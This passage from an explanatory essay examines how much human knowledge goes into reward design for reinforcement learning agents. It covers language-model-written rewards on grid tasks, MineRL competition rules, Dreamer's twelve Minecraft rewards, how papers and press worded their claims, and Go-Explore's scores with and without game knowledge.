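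GPT-4's general knowledge of the game was not enough by itself. With only the designer, the agent succeeded in 35.1 percent of episodes, fewer than with imitation alone. Adding the critic raised this to 40.5 percent. Using the analyst instead of the critic, which gave GPT-4 information about the agent's failures, raised it to 43.1 percent.

On the full diamond task, the GPT-4 rewards raised the success rate from 28.8 to 36.5 percent in forests and from 0 to 28.1 percent on plains, where trees are rare. But people had chosen which four stages to reward: getting logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds. They had also trained the agent on 153 hours of play by another program with hand-written controls. GPT-4 wrote the rewards for progress between these stages, such as getting closer to a tree. To calculate that reward, the code used the exact distance to every kind of block in view, which the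 agent itself didn't receive.

### How written rewards fail

Wang and colleagues studied such failures more systematically. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a reward function for each of several grid tasks, and PPO trained an agent with it. They found two common faults:

- Reward flooding: small rewards for ordinary steps outweigh the reward for finishing. One function paid 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and finished the task in only about 5 percent of episodes.
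- Misunderstanding the interface: the code confuses one action with another, or uses information that the game doesn't provide.

More rarely, the added rewards were too small to have any effect.

To repair a function, the researchers first trained an agent with it for 500 episodes. If the agent earned a lot of reward but rarely succeeded, a program warned Haiku about flooding. If it earned little and rarely succeeded, the program warned that the shaping might be too weak. Haiku then rewrote the function, up to three times.

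| Task | No shaping | First draft | After repairs | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey: key, door, goal (8-by-8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup: key, door, box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap: get past lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find the exit | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

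Shaping helped a great deal in tasks with a key, where one step makes the next possible. In the two navigation tasks, agents did best without shaping, and in FourRooms even the human-written reward made them worse. Minecraft's chain of tools is more like the key tasks.

On the DoorKey grid, success depended almost entirely on which reward function Haiku wrote. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 points across ten functions, but only 0.3 points across ten agents trained with the same function. Two functions that Haiku writes for the same task can therefore lead to success rates near 100% and near 0%.

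The repairs account for less of the improvement than the table suggests. When Haiku was given only the training results and asked to improve its function, the success rates were 68.6 percent on DoorKey and 11.5 percent on KeyCorridor. When it was also given a general list of common faults, but no diagnosis of its own function, the rates rose to 87.6 and 70.7 percent. Adding the diagnosis may have helped a little more, but the difference wasn't statistically clear.

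In a stricter test, three language models received the list of faults and a full description of the interface before writing their first draft. Repairs then made no significant difference for any model on either task. First drafts by Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three, already led to success rates of 91 and 84 percent. Much of the apparent benefit of repair therefore came from advice the researchers had written, which a model can use just as well in its first draft.

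A wrong diagnosis can also make a reward worse. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the program always measured high rewards and a success rate of zero. It kept warning about flooding, and Haiku responded by removing rewards that had been useful.

### Has the knowledge only moved?

A critic can accept all these results and still argue that the knowledge simply comes from the data instead of the designer. Identifying the source of each part of the reward helps assess this objection.

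| Method | Subgoals | Order | Detection of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanitscheider and colleagues | A list of 107 items from the researchers | The agent's learning progress | The game's inventory |
| Patil and colleagues | Events shared by ten successful recordings | The same recordings | Matching with the recordings; the game for the diamond |
| Fan and colleagues | None, only one instruction per task | None | A video model for progress; the game for success |
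| Li and colleagues | Four stages from the researchers, with details from GPT-4 | Imitated play | GPT-4's code, using information from the game |
| Wang and colleagues | A language model | The task description and the language model | The model's code, using information from the game |

More recent systems divide the work in other ways. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model decides what an agent should practice in Craftax, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. The goals and their definitions of success are ready-made, and the agent earns a point only for reaching the selected goal, not for progress towards it. In *CRAFT* (2025), a language model writes and revises a reward for each subtask of a job that several robots do together, but people give it an example reward function and helper code. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses AI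 models to produce reward machines, the format that Toro Icarte proposed for showing agents how their reward works.

The critic is right about much of this. Patil and colleagues needed players who had already found diamonds, so their method can't supply subgoals for a task that nobody has completed. MineCLIP depends on people who explained what they were doing. Wang and colleagues say they can't tell whether their language models' training data included descriptions or code for the grid tasks. If it did, a person may have written something close to the right reward before the experiment.

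But a designer with a reusable source of rewards needs to know less about the next task. Fan and colleagues took an agent trained with MineCLIP on twelve tasks and gave it two new ones, hunting pigs and collecting spider string. At first it succeeded in less than 2 percent of episodes. After brief further training with MineCLIP's scores, it succeeded in 46 and 37 percent, respectively. The researchers only had to write a new instruction for each task. The agent's existing skills also mattered, since agents that started from scratch with the same scores and the same amount of practice reached only 0 and 13 percent.

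The source of a reward also doesn't determine how much of the solution it contains. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes methods in which an expert who already has the best policy designs the rewards, and another in which the agent designs its own rewards as it learns, without an expert. A critic could fairly say that the expert's rewards come from the solution, but the agent's can't, because nobody involved has the solution yet.

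Changing the rules of the game would help distinguish between the two views. Suppose Minecraft's recipes changed so that a pickaxe required gravel and wheat seeds. Recordings and videos of the old game, or a language model that had only read about the old recipes, would then lead the agent to the wrong materials. A bonus for new items would still work, because the agent would discover the new recipes by trying them.

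## What competition rules and published claims count as human knowledge

The organizers of the MineRL competitions had to put in writing what counts as human knowledge, because they could disqualify teams for using it. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules*, published for the 2020 contest on the platform that hosted it, required every team to train its model "without relying on human domain knowledge". AIcrowd repeated this requirement for the research track in 2021. The organizers gave examples of what they meant:

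| Part of the system | Banned | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Extra points for approaching objects that look like trees | A novelty bonus, which the rules call a curiosity reward |
| Actions | A ready-made command to walk forward for two seconds | Skills that the agent learns |
| Choice between policies | A hand-written rule that depends on what the agent is carrying | A learned rule |
| Observations | A hand-written edge detector | Combining several recent frames |

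The organizers also changed the game's textures for the final round, so code written to spot a particular shade of bark might stop working.

Yet the organizers gave every team more than 60 million recorded steps of human play, over 800 hours. In these rules, "human domain knowledge" therefore means knowledge that someone writes into the program, and there was no limit on what an agent could learn from watching people. Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, explain that hand-engineered features for one environment don't demonstrate fundamental improvements in algorithms.

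The organizers' own tests show how much a reward for approaching something can matter. In a simpler Minecraft task, the agent has a compass and gets 100 points for reaching a place 64 metres away. A second version adds a reward for getting closer, worth up to 64 points in total. The organizers trained a DQN agent that had first learned from human recordings, and reported its average score over its best 100 consecutive episodes. Without the distance reward it averaged 6 points, so it reached the target in about 6 percent of those episodes. With the distance reward it averaged 95 points. At most 64 of those can come from getting closer, so it reached the target in at least 31 percent of them. A team that wrote a similar reward for approaching trees could have gained a large lead without a better learning method.

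### A reward that every team receives

The official diamond task still included rewards for the eleven items before the diamond. AIcrowd called them "auxiliary rewards for obtaining prerequisite items". Guss and his colleagues say they added them because the task is so difficult, and that an agent has practically no chance of finding a diamond by naive random exploration. A team given a reward only for the diamond would have broken the rules by adding the other eleven itself.

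This makes sense in a contest. When all teams receive the same reward, it gives none of them extra knowledge, though it may suit some algorithms better than others. But every agent still learns from the reward which items matter, so the winning score only measures how far a method gets with that information.

The organizers also used the same points to score the entries, so officially the twelve rewards were the task and did not count as shaping. A critic could reply that the organizers named the task ObtainDiamond and wouldn't have rewarded agents for obtaining a furnace if they could have found diamonds without that reward.

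The organizers didn't allow even obvious additions to the reward. On the competition's forum, a participant, jonchuang, asked whether a team could subtract points when an episode ended early because the agent had drowned or been killed. Brandon Houghton, one of the organizers, replied that this would be manual reward shaping and wasn't allowed. He wanted methods that would also work on other problems. He added that agents shouldn't need the penalty, because all rewards in the task are positive and an agent that dies can't collect more.

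The knowledge that dying is bad applies to almost any game and is far less specific than a list of Minecraft tools. Houghton still ruled it out, which suggests that the organizers cared more about who supplied the knowledge than how much was supplied. He allowed algorithms that change the reward automatically, such as hindsight experience replay. Teams could also rescale the official rewards or set some to zero, as long as this didn't depend on the agent's state. A team could therefore have switched off eleven rewards and trained for the diamond alone.

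Dreamer wasn't an entry, and its setup would have broken the research track's rules, which banned most hand-written help. Hafner's team chose its 25 actions by hand and subtracted points for lost health, a penalty close to the one Houghton rejected. They also trained it for far longer than the rules allowed. But Dreamer used no recordings of human play, which the competition allowed and which Guss and his colleagues had expected to be crucial. Both the competition and Hafner's team kept the twelve rewards.

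### The wording of the Dreamer papers

Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, define training "from scratch" as training that carries over no information from earlier training, whether in saved network weights or in any other form. Dreamer meets that definition, which covers what the agent has learned before it starts but not what its designers put into the task.

Lay readers can easily miss this. ZME Science wrote that Dreamer "figured it all out from scratch", which seems to include working out that it needed a furnace. The article also said that after nine days Dreamer could mine a diamond in about 30 minutes, much like a skilled player. But 30 minutes is the maximum length of an episode, and at the end of training Dreamer found a diamond in only about one in 250 episodes. Hafner and colleagues could mislead readers in a similar way when they write in a caption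 in the preprint that Dreamer discovers diamonds "reliably", meaning that every training run found at least one.

"Without human data" is accurate if "data" means recordings of people playing. But people did give the agent information about the task, through the list of rewarded items and the set of actions. Scientific American made this easier to miss by contrasting Dreamer with earlier attempts that relied on videos or on "researchers leading systems through the steps", though it also reported the twelve rewards.

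The term "sparse rewards" is harder to judge because its meaning varies even within MineRL. In the compass task, the sparse version gives a single reward at the end. In the diamond task, the ordinary version rewards only the first copy of an item, while the dense version rewards every copy, according to a reply to lugi7's question *The difference between ObtainDiamondVectorObf and ObtainDiamondDenseVectorObf*. Dreamer's reward is sparse compared with that dense version. It also fits Hafner and his colleagues' usage, because it is zero on nearly every step. But once Dreamer has a log, a single command makes planks and earns the next point. A lay reader who sees "sparse rewards" in a sentence about diamonds could easily assume that only the diamond earns a reward.

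In the preprint, Hafner and his colleagues write that earlier approaches to the diamond task needed "human data or domain-specific heuristics", which implies that theirs needed neither. That implication is difficult to defend, because their team selected the actions for this one task and the twelve rewards are also specific to it. Their phrase "out of the box" is accurate for the algorithm, which kept its default settings, but not for the game, which they modified.

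In the Nature version, Hafner and colleagues added "to our knowledge" to their claim to be first, but otherwise kept the main wording. The project page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4 as the first agent to obtain diamonds "purely from offline data". The phrase correctly describes Dreamer 4's training, but the claim has a similar gap because it omits the sequence of tasks that the designers wrote for the agent to follow during testing.

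### Is a list of rewards a curriculum?

The bluntest critic on Hacker News objected in particular to the phrase "without human data or curricula". The twelve items run from easy to hard, as lessons in a curriculum usually do, so one could argue that Dreamer had a curriculum.

A curriculum, however, controls what the learner practises and when. Kanitscheider and colleagues' program did this by choosing which item their agent should try to get next. Dreamer faced the same task in every episode. It started in a new world with nothing in its inventory, and all twelve rewards were available.

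The list of rewards doesn't impose an order either, since every item is worth one point. MineRL's original points rise along the chain, so a person could reconstruct most of the order from them. Hafner's team replaced them with equal points to make the total easier to interpret.

The game's recipes impose the order and leave little choice. Twelve items can be arranged in 479,001,600 ways, but a player who makes or mines everything can obtain them for the first time in only six of those orders. Only the positions of the stick and the furnace can vary. The stick can come before or after the crafting table, and the furnace can come before the stone pickaxe, between the stone pickaxe and the iron ore, or after the ore. An agent that finds items in village chests may have a few more options.

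The critics are right that the rewards worked like a curriculum, because they let Dreamer master the early items before the later ones. Dreamer had a curriculum if the word covers any design that leads a learner from easy steps to hard ones. But Hafner and his colleagues use the word more narrowly, and they name Kanitscheider and colleagues' changing choice of goals as the kind of curriculum they did not use.

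The claim by Dreamer's designers to be first depends on the phrase "without curricula". Kanitscheider and colleagues' agent had already obtained items that require diamonds, also without human recordings, but it used a curriculum. That curriculum didn't single out the twelve items on the way to a diamond, so "without curricula" doesn't mean that Dreamer's designers supplied less knowledge about diamonds.

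### Reporting scores with and without knowledge

Researchers can avoid much of this argument by reporting both kinds of result. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports both for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player collects keys and moves through many rooms. An agent may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeats four steps:

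1. It picks a situation from the archive.
2. It returns there by loading a saved state of the game.
3. It acts at random for up to 100 steps.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them.

A neural network then learns from the best recordings to play the game when some randomness is added.

Go-Explore groups similar screens together because its archive would soon become too large if it stored every slightly different one. The researchers tried two ways of grouping them. One used no knowledge of the game. It shrank each screen to a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels and grouped screens that looked the same at that size. The other grouped screens by the player's position, the room, the level, and the rooms where the player had found the keys it was holding.

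Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, repeated the comparison with an improved version. These are the average scores of the trained networks:

| Version of Go-Explore | Without game knowledge | With game knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| 2020 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

Go-Explore beat the best earlier algorithm in the 2020 comparison, which scored 11,618, without game knowledge, but it needed that knowledge to beat the human record of about 1.2 million. The knowledge multiplied its score by 15 in the first version and by 40 in the second. Someone who saw only the 1.7 million score could easily credit all of it to the algorithm.

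This knowledge affected which situations Go-Explore remembered and returned to, but it didn't change the game's rewards. When choosing where to return, the 2020 version gave situations one level below the highest level reached a tenth of the weight they would otherwise have had. Situations with the most keys got a bonus. This has part of the effect of a subgoal reward, because it makes the search continue from places where the agent has made progress. A paper could truthfully say that its agent had no shaped reward even if the agent had this much help.

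The column without game knowledge still reflects some human choices. In 2019, the researchers chose the size of the small image by trying many settings. They also removed recordings that would have inflated the scores by exploiting a bug in the game's treasure room. In 2020, the program adjusted the image size automatically.

Loading saved states also helped, which most earlier algorithms couldn't do. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that their claims assume this is acceptable during training. In the 2020 paper, they also tested an agent that had to play its way back to each situation. With game knowledge, it averaged 97,728 points, far less than 1.7 million but still eight times the best earlier score.

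For the diamond task, the same practice would mean training Dreamer once with all twelve rewards and once with a reward for the diamond alone. Hafner and his colleagues report only the first run. Even if the second agent had never found a diamond, publishing that result would have shown how much the other eleven rewards mattered.

### How much information the list contains

A rough calculation can illustrate how small the list is. Minecraft has about 400 items, so naming one of them takes log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Naming twelve items in order takes

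12 × log₂ 400 ≈ 104 bits,

which is as much as 13 characters of ordinary text. The exact number of items hardly matters. Ecosyste.ms lists 391 inventory entries for the environment, which would give 103 bits. If the order is left to the recipes, about 75 bits are enough.

Describing how to obtain the items takes far more than 104 bits. Each of Dreamer's steps is a choice among 25 actions, or about 4.6 bits, so 104 bits would specify only 22 actions, roughly one second of play. The 24,000 steps that an experienced player needs would take about 111,000 bits. Compression could shorten that a great deal, since players often repeat the same action for a long time. But the recorded actions would be useless in the next world, where the trees and diamonds are in different places. A full description would also have to explain how to recognize a tree, find a cave and stay out of lava.

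This supports the defenders' point that the designers specified very little of the behaviour. The list could still have been useful, because bits measure the length of a message and not its value. The code for the combination lock with 12 steps and four actions takes only 24 bits, less than a quarter of the list's 104, yet it is the entire solution and saves millions of attempts. Twelve items drawn at random also take 104 bits to name, and most of them wouldn't help find a diamond.

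How useful a list is also depends on who receives it. A player who knows all the recipes would learn almost nothing from the twelve items. But OpenAI's VPT agent benefited far more from the same rewards after imitating human players than when it started from random behaviour.
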